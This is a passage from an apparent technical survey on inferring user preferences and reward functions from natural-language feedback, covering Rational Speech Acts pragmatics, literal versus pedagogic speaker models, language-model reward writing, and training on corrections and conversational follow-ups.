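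Loop and colleagues found that positive comments tended to be short and general, while negative ones often described a specific problem. An agent that classifies such a complaint as evaluative will lower the weights on every feature of the reply, when it should lower only the weight on the feature at fault. Dissatisfied customers are also often polite, so the pragmatic learner, which treats neutral remarks as praise, may misclassify their dissatisfaction as approval.

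Tone also depends on what the person expected. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and people scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was +9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. The regression would therefore treat the same step as good in the first case and bad in the other two. Kim and colleagues, in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, also found that people's spoken reactions varied with how the robot had performed before. People often reacted before the robot had finished an action, so a comment may not refer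 to the behaviour just before it.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current policy. *QuickLAP* (2025) similarly assumes that a remark conveys a change to the robot's present weights, not their absolute size. In the kettle example, the agent could regress the sentiment on the difference between reply A and its usual replies. If its usual replies are short and have no lists, reply A differs only in having a list, so "Good job" would count as evidence only in favour of lists.

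## Inferring what the speaker implied but did not say

The hand-built pragmatic learner treated every feature a comment left out as bad, which is too harsh for an assistant. It would be better to infer what an omission means from how people choose their words. Cognitive scientists model this with the *Rational Speech Acts* (RSA) framework. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) introduces it with an example in which Alice says "I ate some of the cookies." Her sentence is literally true even if she ate them all, but most people would assume she left a few.

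### Some of the cookies

*Regularized Conventions* (2023) reduces the puzzle to three words, "none", "some" and "all", and three possible facts: Alice ate none of the cookies, only some of them, or all of them. RSA then reasons in three steps:

1. A *literal listener* knows only what the words mean. "Some" is true in two of the three cases, so this listener gives each of them a probability of ½. "All" leaves only one case.
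2. A *speaker* anticipates the literal listener and tends to pick the word that makes the truth seem most likely.
3. A *pragmatic listener* hears the word and uses Bayes' rule to work out which fact would have led the speaker to choose it.

The speaker chooses among words using the usual noisy-choice formula. A word's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth after hearing it. Suppose β = 1 and Alice ate everything. The literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and ½ after hearing "some", so she says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. If she left a few, "some" is the only true word and she always says it. "Some" is therefore three times as likely when cookies remain, and the pragmatic listener is 75% sure that they do. At β = 3, this rises to 90%.

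Similarly, a user who calls a reply "fine" probably didn't think it was excellent. But *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the strength of such inferences varies from one pair of words to another, so a single β won't suit all of them.

### Advice for now and advice for later

The speaker in the cookie example wants the listener to believe the truth, whereas Sumers and colleagues assume that the speaker wants the listener to earn reward. In their game, a guide advises someone picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide sees one patch of three mushrooms and makes one remark. The listener then picks one mushroom from that patch and one from each of several later patches that the guide can't see.

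The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "green is worth 2". A literal listener follows an instruction when that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. The *horizon* H is the number of picks the listener will make, including the first. The value of a remark u is

U(u) = (1/H) · present reward + (1 − 1/H) · future reward

where the future reward is the average per pick on later patches.

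In the kettle example, an instruction might be "cut this to one paragraph", and a description might be "I like short replies". Suppose the instruction is worth 2 now and 0.5 on later tasks, while the description is worth 1 now and 1.5 later.

| Horizon | Value of instruction | Value of description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.45 |

The instruction and the description tie at a horizon of 2, where the one point the instruction gains now equals the one point it loses later. At longer horizons, the description is better.

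The mushroom game has the same pattern. The most valuable mushroom is spotted and green, but only a third of patches have one, so an instruction to take it earns an average of 0.75 on later patches. The description "Green is worth 2" earns about 1.28, and perfect choices would earn 1.75. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), speakers used only descriptions once the horizon exceeded 2. Instructions become more useful when there are more mushrooms to choose from, because a description of one feature is then less likely to single out the best one.

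### What the listener learns from the choice

A listener who doesn't know the horizon can infer it from the form of the remark. Suppose horizons of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the speaker chooses between the two remarks in the table, and β = 3.

| Horizon | Before | After an instruction | After a description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| 4 | 33% | 11% | 60% |

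Whether the speaker gives an instruction or a description helps the listener judge how far to generalise. An instruction probably means that the named option is better than the others available now, but it gives little evidence about any other options. A description probably reflects a reward weight that matters in many situations.

A description is also evidence about the features it omits. Suppose an agent knows that a user gives brevity a weight of 2, and thinks the weight on lists is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4. The user has time for one remark, and the benefit of describing a feature equals its weight. At β = 1, the user would say "I like short replies" with probability 0.881 if the weight on lists is 0, 0.5 if it is 2, and 0.119 if it is 4. Hearing that remark lowers the agent's average estimate for lists from 2 to 0.98, whereas the hand-built learner would have lowered it far below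 zero. The user would also have had reason to mention a strong dislike of lists, so not mentioning them moves the estimate towards zero from either side.

### Testing the model on human guides

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, each visiting one, two or four patches. The guides chose each remark from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. They got no feedback on what the tourists picked, so they had to rely on their own sense of what would help.

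They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest. The researchers then gave all 2,772 remarks to different artificial listeners and measured how well each listener chose on new patches after one remark. They also let the listeners learn from the reward of each pick as well as the remark, and measured regret, the reward lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

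| Listener | Reward per new patch | Regret over 25 picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on new patches than the one that knew it, but slightly worse on regret. It probably did better on new patches because guides didn't follow the theory exactly, so a remark was sometimes a better clue to its scope than the tourist's itinerary. The researchers had tuned β on the same remarks, but the listener that inferred the horizon earned at least 0.85 at all ten values they tried.

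Compared with literal reading, pragmatic reading raised the reward from an instruction by 0.42 on average but lowered the reward from a description by 0.07. Under the model, guides care only about the tourist's reward, so they might exaggerate and call spots worth 2 when they are worth 1. A listener who hears "spots are worth 1" therefore still considers 2 plausible. But the guides almost always told the truth. An agent that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned just under 0.98.

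Reading instructions literally causes another problem. In 57% of cases, the guide named a mushroom that was a good choice in that patch but not the best kind overall. The literal listener kept taking that kind whenever it appeared, even after learning that another was worth more.

### Separating a request from a preference

The guides had to choose one form or the other, but an ordinary remark can do both jobs. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" asks for a booking and may also express a lasting preference for JetBlue. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model such remarks as a mixture:

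P(u | ξ, w) = α · P(u | ξ) + (1 − α) · P(u | w)

Here ξ is the option the person wants and w is their list of weights. The first term is how likely they are to use the words u to pick out that option from the others on offer. The second is how likely they are to use u to describe their preferences. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's nearsightedness.

Suppose our kettle user says "I'll take the short one." If they are only picking out reply A, which they could equally well have called "the one with the list", we learn nothing from the wording about why they want it. If they are describing their preferences, the wording is evidence that they want brevity, and we can give it the same probabilities as the stated reason in the earlier example.

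| Hypothesis | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity matters | 0.389 | 0.538 | 0.686 |
| Lists matter | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| Neither matters | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.221 |

The agent learns only from the choice of A when α = 1, and treats the remark as a full explanation when α = 0.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired crowdworkers as customers and booking assistants. Each customer got hidden weights on eight features of flights, such as price and airline, and described the flight they wanted from a set of three. The 813 games produced 2,568 remarks. The researchers then used each model's estimated weights to choose from 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

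The mixture with α = 0.5 chose correctly 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for α = 1 and 57.8% for α = 0, so most of its gain over α = 1 comes from treating words as descriptions. For scale, knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would give 60.2%. The choice of flight added more in later rounds, because customers kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice was evidence about all eight.

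Modelling the speaker's alternatives also improved the score. The version that treated the words as a description chosen from several possible remarks scored 57.8%, while two versions that predicted the weights directly from the words scored 53.6% and 52.7%. However, the test used the 91 highest-scoring games, so ordinary users would probably be harder to understand.

A fixed α is a weakness, because some remarks are mostly requests and others mostly descriptions. If the model had always used the reading that worked better, its accuracy would have been 62.9%. For a remark like "i like the cheap jetblue flight", Lin and colleagues see no easy way to tell whether the person likes JetBlue or is just identifying a flight.

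More recent assistants still struggle to generalise. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that language models did worse when they had to infer a related preference from one the user had expressed. They can also generalise too far, for example by giving a short answer to someone who usually likes brevity but now needs full safety instructions. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this by keeping the preference and request the same and changing only the situation.

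### When the agent has the wrong model of the speaker

Pragmatic inference can backfire if people don't choose their words as the model assumes. Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that literal interpretation is safer. They study demonstrations, but the same logic applies to the cookie example.

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a *literal* person, who only wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach the robot, would walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes a literal person infers a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person becomes certain that it's forbidden, and may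 be wrong if the person wasn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, or tied, the pairs are:

1. Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pedagogic robot

A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is, by definition, the best response to a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, because the pedagogic person adapts to the robot. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. Mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is therefore at least as bad as the opposite mistake.

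The pedagogic robot would still be the better choice if everyone taught as the model predicts. Milli and Dragan tested this with demonstrations from 60 people, who walked through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away points. Some people earned points only for their own walk. Others were told that a learner would see it, and they earned the learner's points too. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference wasn't significant.

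One reason is that only 70% of these teachers fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, that mixture of teachers cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy by about ten percentage points and hardly affected the literal robot's. But the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate, so the teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

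### Can a better model of the speaker help?

One remedy is to let the agent infer what kind of speaker it is dealing with, as Sumers's listener infers the horizon. Milli and Dragan tried something similar by giving the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve.

They prove that a model can get better at predicting what people do and worse at revealing what they want. Their proof uses nine observations, which we can turn into remarks. Three come from users who like brevity: two say "nice and short" and one says "good job". Six come from users who like lists: two say "good job" and four say "nice list". Two models agree about the first group but not the second:

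| Remark from a user who likes lists | Model 1 | Model 2 | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Good job" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "Nice list" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model 2 gives better inferences about this group, even though Model 1 describes the group exactly and assigns the nine remarks four times the probability that Model 2 does. The only ambiguous remark is "good job". If the agent starts from even odds and hears it, Model 1 leaves each preference at 50%, while Model 2 gives lists 67%. Two of the three people who said "good job" did like lists. Model 2's error happens to compensate for the agent's wrong starting odds, since most of these users like lists. Developers should therefore test a speaker model on whether it recovers preferences they already know. Sumers and colleagues did this when they chose β by the reward their listeners earned.

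The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Milli and Dragan's literal robot already infers the reward from people's choices, assuming that they tend to choose good actions. Sumers's literal listener just obeys instructions, without inferring a reward from them. Pragmatic reading did much better on instructions because it added an inference that Milli and Dragan's literal robot already makes. On descriptions, pragmatic reading adds inferences about what the speaker could have said instead, and it did slightly worse than literal reading, as Milli and Dragan would expect.

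A literal reading can also rest on a wrong model of the person. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly modelling them as ordinary noisy choosers harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away.

The task affects how much accuracy a pragmatic listener loses when the speaker is more explicit. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated a game in which a listener identifies a picture from a short message. Pragmatic listening raised accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% with concise speakers, and did no harm with wordier ones, where accuracy was 85.5% without it and 85.6% with it. The speaker's explicitness affected accuracy much more than the listener's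 reasoning did. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should try making robots easier to teach.

With real language, it is also hard to determine which other remarks the speaker considered. Sumers's listener considered 25 possible remarks, and Lin and colleagues used short remarks from their training data. If a user never thought of mentioning lists, their silence is not evidence of how they feel about lists. Treating it as evidence is the choice-set error that Freedman and colleagues describe. The reassuring theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* also doesn't cover every remark. It requires that an action which becomes less likely as a weight rises never becomes more likely again. A bare mention of a feature can violate this condition, because people are more likely to mention features they hate or love than features they are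 indifferent to.

### Adapting to an unreliable speaker

People adjust their inferences to the speaker. Listeners who hear "the big cake" usually expect a smaller cake nearby. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment by Grodner and Sedivy in which listeners made this kind of inference with one speaker and showed no sign of it with another.

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models adapt too. The models built towers of blocks from instructions that sometimes left out the colour or the number. The natural inference is to copy the previous tower. This was always right for one speaker, Pia, but for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Lisa. A correct tower earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. Asking therefore has a higher expected score than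 guessing when the guess is less than 75% likely to be right, so a builder who knew both speakers would ask about all 12 of Lisa's incomplete instructions and none of Pia's.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of these models, all from 2025, came close to that strategy. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence instead of asking questions. GPT-5.1's ratings were clearly lower for Lisa's incomplete instructions than for Pia's, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, but it didn't use this difference to decide when to ask. In an earlier version of the task, people who asked at least one question did so in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, even though their questions went unanswered.

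## Using language models and learned encoders to interpret comments

The regression method learned nothing useful from "I'm reading this on my phone with one hand" because no word in it matched a feature. A language model can guess that someone doing this wants less text. The simplest way to use this ability is to keep the list of features and replace only the hand-written patterns with a language model. *QuickLAP* uses a language model to identify the features that a remark concerns and then to determine how they should change. It uses the answers in a Bayesian update of the reward weights. Someone still has to write the list of features, but other methods are designed to work without one.

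### Comments as directions

People often say how a behaviour should change, for example "move farther from the stove". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) represents such a comment as a direction in a space that also contains trajectories.

They first train two encoders. A neural network turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and a pretrained language model called T5 turns each sentence into a vector ψ. Each training example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence about how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is correct whenever B is faster, even if everyone would like the robot to slow down. The loss is

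loss = −ln σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for speed and the second for distance from the stove. (Real encoders learn numbers with no such neat meaning.) If A is (0.6, 0.2), B is (0.6, 0.7) and "move farther from the stove" is (0, 1), the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Training lowers the loss by lining up the comment with the difference between the trajectories.

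The comment pointed in the right direction 84.9% and 82.9% of the time on new sentences and trajectories in two simulated tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures fell to 76.3% and 73.4% when T5 stayed fixed and only the trajectory encoder learned.

To learn a user's reward function, the robot shows one trajectory and the user says how to improve it. Adding the trajectory's vector φ to the comment's vector ψ gives an imaginary improved trajectory, φ + ψ, which the Bradley–Terry formula treats as preferred to the original. A second loss term also treats φ + ψ as preferred to φ + ψ′, where ψ′ represents another comment the user could have made. This is pragmatic inference again, since it uses what the user chose not to say.

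Yang and colleagues use a neural network as the reward model, but the update is easier to follow with a linear reward, w · φ. One gradient step of size 1 then changes the weights by

Δw = [1 − σ(w · ψ)] ψ + [1 − σ(w · (ψ − ψ′))] (ψ − ψ′)

If both weights start at zero and ψ′ is "move faster", or (1, 0), the first term is (0, 0.5) and the second is (−0.5, 0.5), so the new weights are (−0.5, 1). These weights reward distance from the stove, but they also penalize speed, only because the user didn't ask for it. If the second term averages over "move faster" and "move slower", the effects on speed cancel. The set of alternative comments therefore needs to be balanced.

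The trajectory φ doesn't appear in this update, so with a linear reward, "move farther" has the same effect whether the robot passed five centimetres from the stove or two metres. A neural network can learn the difference, but only from enough comments. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, adds a model of the speaker that does depend on the trajectory. In this model, a comment tends to point from the trajectory shown towards the user's ideal one. The robot uses the model to show trajectories whose comments should be most informative.

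In Yang's study, ten people taught a robot arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Each answered 20 questions with comments and 20 with comparisons. In a survey afterwards, the comment method scored 23.9% higher on average. It also took 11.3% less time per question, even though people had to type, probably because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine people found comments time-efficient and only one found comparisons time-efficient, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight versus six). In a separate group of ten, Hirota and colleagues chose trajectories with their speaker model instead of at random, which raised survey scores by a further 8.31%.

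These conditions suited the encoders, which had trained on the same kitchen with 297 sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Participants had instructions to care about exactly those things. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't handle comments about objects missing from its training data. The method needs no list of features to interpret a comment, but it still depends on what the designers thought to include in the training data.

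### Comments as labels on situations

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, use a general language model, which needs no training on the task. They tested it on an agent that had to follow a hidden path across a grid. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent follows the path it currently thinks best, and a person who can see the right path comments on it.
2. The language model receives the comment, the agent's path and the positions of landmarks, such as a clock.
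3. It decides whether the comment is an evaluation or a correction, finds the squares it refers to, and labels each one good or bad.
4. The agent updates its reward model with these labels and plans a new path.

For each square, the agent keeps separate counts of good and bad labels, both starting at 0.5. The estimated reward is the good count divided by the total, so one good label raises it from 0.5 to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In larger tasks, a neural network learns from the labels instead. A comment such as "go above the clock" can label squares the agent has never visited, which neither praise nor a comparison of two paths can do.

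Twenty-six people took part, giving four rounds of feedback on each path. When they had instructions on how to phrase their comments, the agent ended up following the exact path in 25.5% of runs. It never did so after four comparisons, or after comments from people without instructions. Comments without instructions gave no lower average error than comparisons. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the language model had no access to the path or the star.

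A stronger language model helped about as much as the instructions did. The average error was 4.7 steps out of 10 for GPT-3.5 with instructed comments and 4.5 for the best model tested with uninstructed comments. Combining the best model with instructed comments reduced the error to 2.3.

The test was somewhat unfair to the method that learns from comparisons. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues matched the number of rounds, not the time people spent, and the average comment was 17 words long. The comparison method also used a crude rule that gave credit or blame to every square on which the two paths differed. Someone who can see the right path can practically dictate it, whereas the kettle user doesn't have the ideal reply in front of them. Comments had a larger advantage in tests with a robot arm and a Rubik's cube, but one of the researchers wrote those comments, and the ones for the cube stated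 the goal outright.

### Comments as edits to a program

A language model can also write the reward function. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a goal in plain words and a description of the robot's surroundings as Python classes. GPT-4 wrote a program that calculates the reward at each step, and the researchers trained a policy on it. A user then watched a video of the result and commented, and GPT-4 revised the program. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the first version did about as well as reward code written by experts. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from a good example, but the improvement was smaller without one. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, based on the videos and learning curves.

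Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, extended this approach to a racing game. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which could process video as well as text, compared the agents in pairs, and the system used a Bradley–Terry fit to pick the best one. A person then commented only on that agent.

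| Method | Runs with acceptable driving | Runs that beat the expert-designed agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments (as in *Text2Reward*) | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

"Acceptable" means no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five agents trained on the experts' reward function. With ten runs each, the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the human comments clearly mattered. Those comments all came from one of the researchers, so ordinary players might do worse.

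The system chose five reward functions to train agents on by scoring how well each agreed with earlier comparisons. The same kind of score had helped Muslimani's practitioners, but Ma and colleagues found that it needs about 100 comparisons to be reliable, and each run collected at most 40. Training several agents therefore probably helped because there were more agents to choose from.

A reward program is easy to inspect. It might be a sum such as

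reward = 1 × progress − 5 × contact − 2 × off-track

and anyone can see what a comment about bumping changed. The weights remain a weak point. When Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights in the generated functions, nearly all of them could be made to match the best one. The language model had therefore written much the same terms each time and mainly varied in how it weighted them. People have trouble choosing weights too, so it may be better to let the language model write the terms and fit the weights to comparisons.

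The other drawback is the time it takes. Every comment leads to a new round of training, and a full run in this game takes about ten days. The program can also refer only to quantities that the software measures, such as contact between cars in a racing game, and no variable measures whether a reply is tactful.

### Training on corrections without a reward

Imitation learning from language feedback trains a model without a reward function. A person comments on one of the model's outputs, such as a summary. A language model writes several revisions, and another model selects the one that best follows the comment. Developers then train the original model to produce the selected revisions. For the kettle question, the comment "say how long to leave the vinegar in" would lead to a revised reply that gives the time, and the model would learn to write replies like it.

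This method makes direct use of detailed comments that would be hard to express as reward weights, and it has no learned reward for a policy to exploit. But it produces nothing that can score a new reply, so each further round of training needs new comments. It also gives no explicit estimate of how much the user values a quality such as brevity.

In its developers' tests on summaries, this method did better than training on summaries written by people. One round of the method did worse than generating 64 summaries and picking the best with a reward model fitted to comparisons. Using that reward model to pick from the retrained model's summaries worked best, so the comments and the comparisons seem to have provided different information.

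### Applying a comment too widely

A correction to one reply doesn't show where else it should apply. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied comments with limited scope, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." For each of 100 comments, GPT-4 wrote prompts to which the comment applied and similar prompts to which it didn't, called *near-scope* prompts. If a user wants only code in answer to Python questions, a near-scope prompt might be a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular.

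Their method, C3PO, has the model answer the first kind of prompt and then revise its answers to follow the comment. It trains on the revisions as winners and the originals as losers, using DPO. On near-scope and unrelated prompts, it trains the model to keep giving its original answers:

loss = DPO loss (comment applies) + λ₁ · imitation loss (unrelated) + λ₂ · imitation loss (near-scope)

The table shows how much each method changed the model's answers. A 1 in the first column would mean that every answer follows the comment much better than before, and a 0 in the second column would mean no change.

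| Method | Change where the comment applies | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment added to every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating the revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| DPO on the revisions alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Adding the comment to every prompt changed the answers a lot where the comment was irrelevant, despite an instruction to use it only when relevant. The model was small and dates from 2023, so newer models probably judge relevance better. The second column also averages the size of changes in either direction, so it would be above zero even if the answers varied only at random.

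Stephan and colleagues show that training on such pairs implies a reward. A reply's reward is the logarithm of how much more likely it is among the revisions than among the originals, the same formula Pukdee and colleagues derived. Because each revision is an edited original, not an independent draw, the formula is only an approximation.

To check for overreach, developers can write near-scope prompts for each comment and compare the model's answers before and after training. They should also generate the original model's answers twice to see how much they vary without training. The user should confirm some of the prompts, because in this study GPT-4 decided where each comment applied.

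### Vague words

When Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, it learned to lie the wrong way up. One comment about its torso fixed this, but only because someone had watched the result and noticed the mistake.

An interpreter can try to resolve vague wording from context. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model rewrite an ambiguous instruction after seeing a demonstration of what the person wants. The rewrites were correct 76.4% of the time, and learning from them improved the reward model's performance on new preferences. However, the language model usually produced only one reading per instruction (1.12 on average), even though it was wrong almost a quarter of the time.

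Disagreement between language models is a warning that a label may be wrong. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had five models interpret the same comments about the grid. Labels that all five produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced, so the agent would have done better without the latter. Giving participants instructions raised the share of labels that at least three models agreed on from 48.5% to 73.3%. An agent can keep the labels that most models agree on and ask the user about the rest, for example by showing one behaviour for each interpretation.

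### Filling gaps with assumptions

Agreement is no protection when the models share a wrong assumption about what people want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* relies on such assumptions by design. Its system, FLEX, uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features after each comment. Told not to spill coffee on a laptop, it adds distance from the laptop as a feature, widens this to all electronics, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. Demonstrations then set the weights. (It therefore learns nothing about weights from a comment like "stay even further away".)

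Widening a feature is often the right choice. In a simulated test where the robot needed to widen a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a method that could only add features scored 0.59. The 12 participants in a study also rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods.

But the researchers assigned the participants' preferences, and all of them were conventional: keep coffee away from electronics, candles away from paper, and bowling balls away from glass. So the language model's guesses about people in general were right for each participant. If a real user complained about the laptop only because they needed room to open the lid, FLEX would start avoiding their phone as well. The paper acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

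One check is to run the interpreter again without the comment. If it produces nearly the same reward function, that function came from the model's assumptions and not from the user. In a similar test in the racing experiment, replacing the person's comments with a language model's cut the number of acceptable runs from ten to three. The other check is to recruit people with unusual preferences, or assign such preferences to participants, and measure whether the agent still learns what they want.

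## Learning from what users say during ordinary use

The people in the experiments described so far knew that somebody wanted their feedback. Users of an assistant mostly carry on with their task, but their next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. If reply A leaves out how long the vinegar should stay in the kettle, the user may ask, "How long do I leave it in?"

The noisy-choice model applies here because the user chooses the next message from everything they could have written. Suppose that when a reply omits the soaking time, people who need it ask for it 50% of the time and people who don't need it ask 2% of the time. The question then multiplies the odds that this user needs the soaking time by 25. A correction is clearer evidence because it specifies what was wrong. A rephrased request suggests that the reply didn't give the user what they wanted, although they may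 have changed their mind.

Silence is much weaker evidence. The user may have descaled the kettle, or given up and searched elsewhere. If 70% of satisfied users and 60% of dissatisfied users leave without replying, silence raises the probability that a user is satisfied from 50% to only 54%.

Estimates of how common such feedback is vary widely. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 conversations from WildChat, a log of chats that people shared in exchange for free use of GPT models. They found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages, and praise was rare. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports machine-made labels that show dissatisfaction in 12% of nearly 89,000 WildChat conversations and satisfaction in 5%. The estimates differ partly because Liu and colleagues' conversations all had a second user message, and because they counted rephrasings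 and requests for clarification as negative feedback.

Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for it in whole conversations, the model found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback and was right about 61% of the messages it flagged.

### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

A language model can often correct its reply once it has read the user's complaint, but it forgets the lesson when the conversation ends. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training signal, without a reward model or any labels. Their method works on *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time:

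1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes a reply, y.
2. The user sends a follow-up message, o.
3. The system adds o to the original prompt, introduces it as a future message from the user and tells the model to let it guide the answer.
4. The model recalculates the probability of each token in the reply it has already written. It doesn't write a new one.
5. Training makes tokens whose probability rose more likely under the original prompt, and tokens whose probability fell less likely.

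The signal for the i-th token is the change in its log-probability:

Aᵢ = ln π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − ln π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Suppose this complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.05. The signals are ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 and ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.48, so training hardly changes the "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including the correct answer.

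On average, this update moves the model's probabilities towards those it would have had if given the follow-up in advance. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method *self-distillation* because the model acts as its own teacher. If the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. For instance, the message "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email produced signals close to zero throughout. Some changes of topic gave a slightly positive signal, as if the user had mildly approved of the reply.

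### When the signal would equal the reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their signal matches the user's hidden reward under two assumptions, which they call clearly idealised. One is that the user picks the follow-up by a noisy choice:

P(o | x, y) = P(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)) / Z(x, y)

Here P(o | x) is how likely the message is before anyone sees the reply, r(x, y, o) is the reward for the reply together with the follow-up, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The other assumption is that the model, after reading the follow-up, updates its reply by Bayes' rule, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · P(o | x, y). The signal for the whole reply, averaged over the follow-ups the user might send, is then

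r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y)

where r(x, y) is the average reward of the reply. Because Z depends on the reply, this ranks replies by reward only if Z is about the same for all of them.

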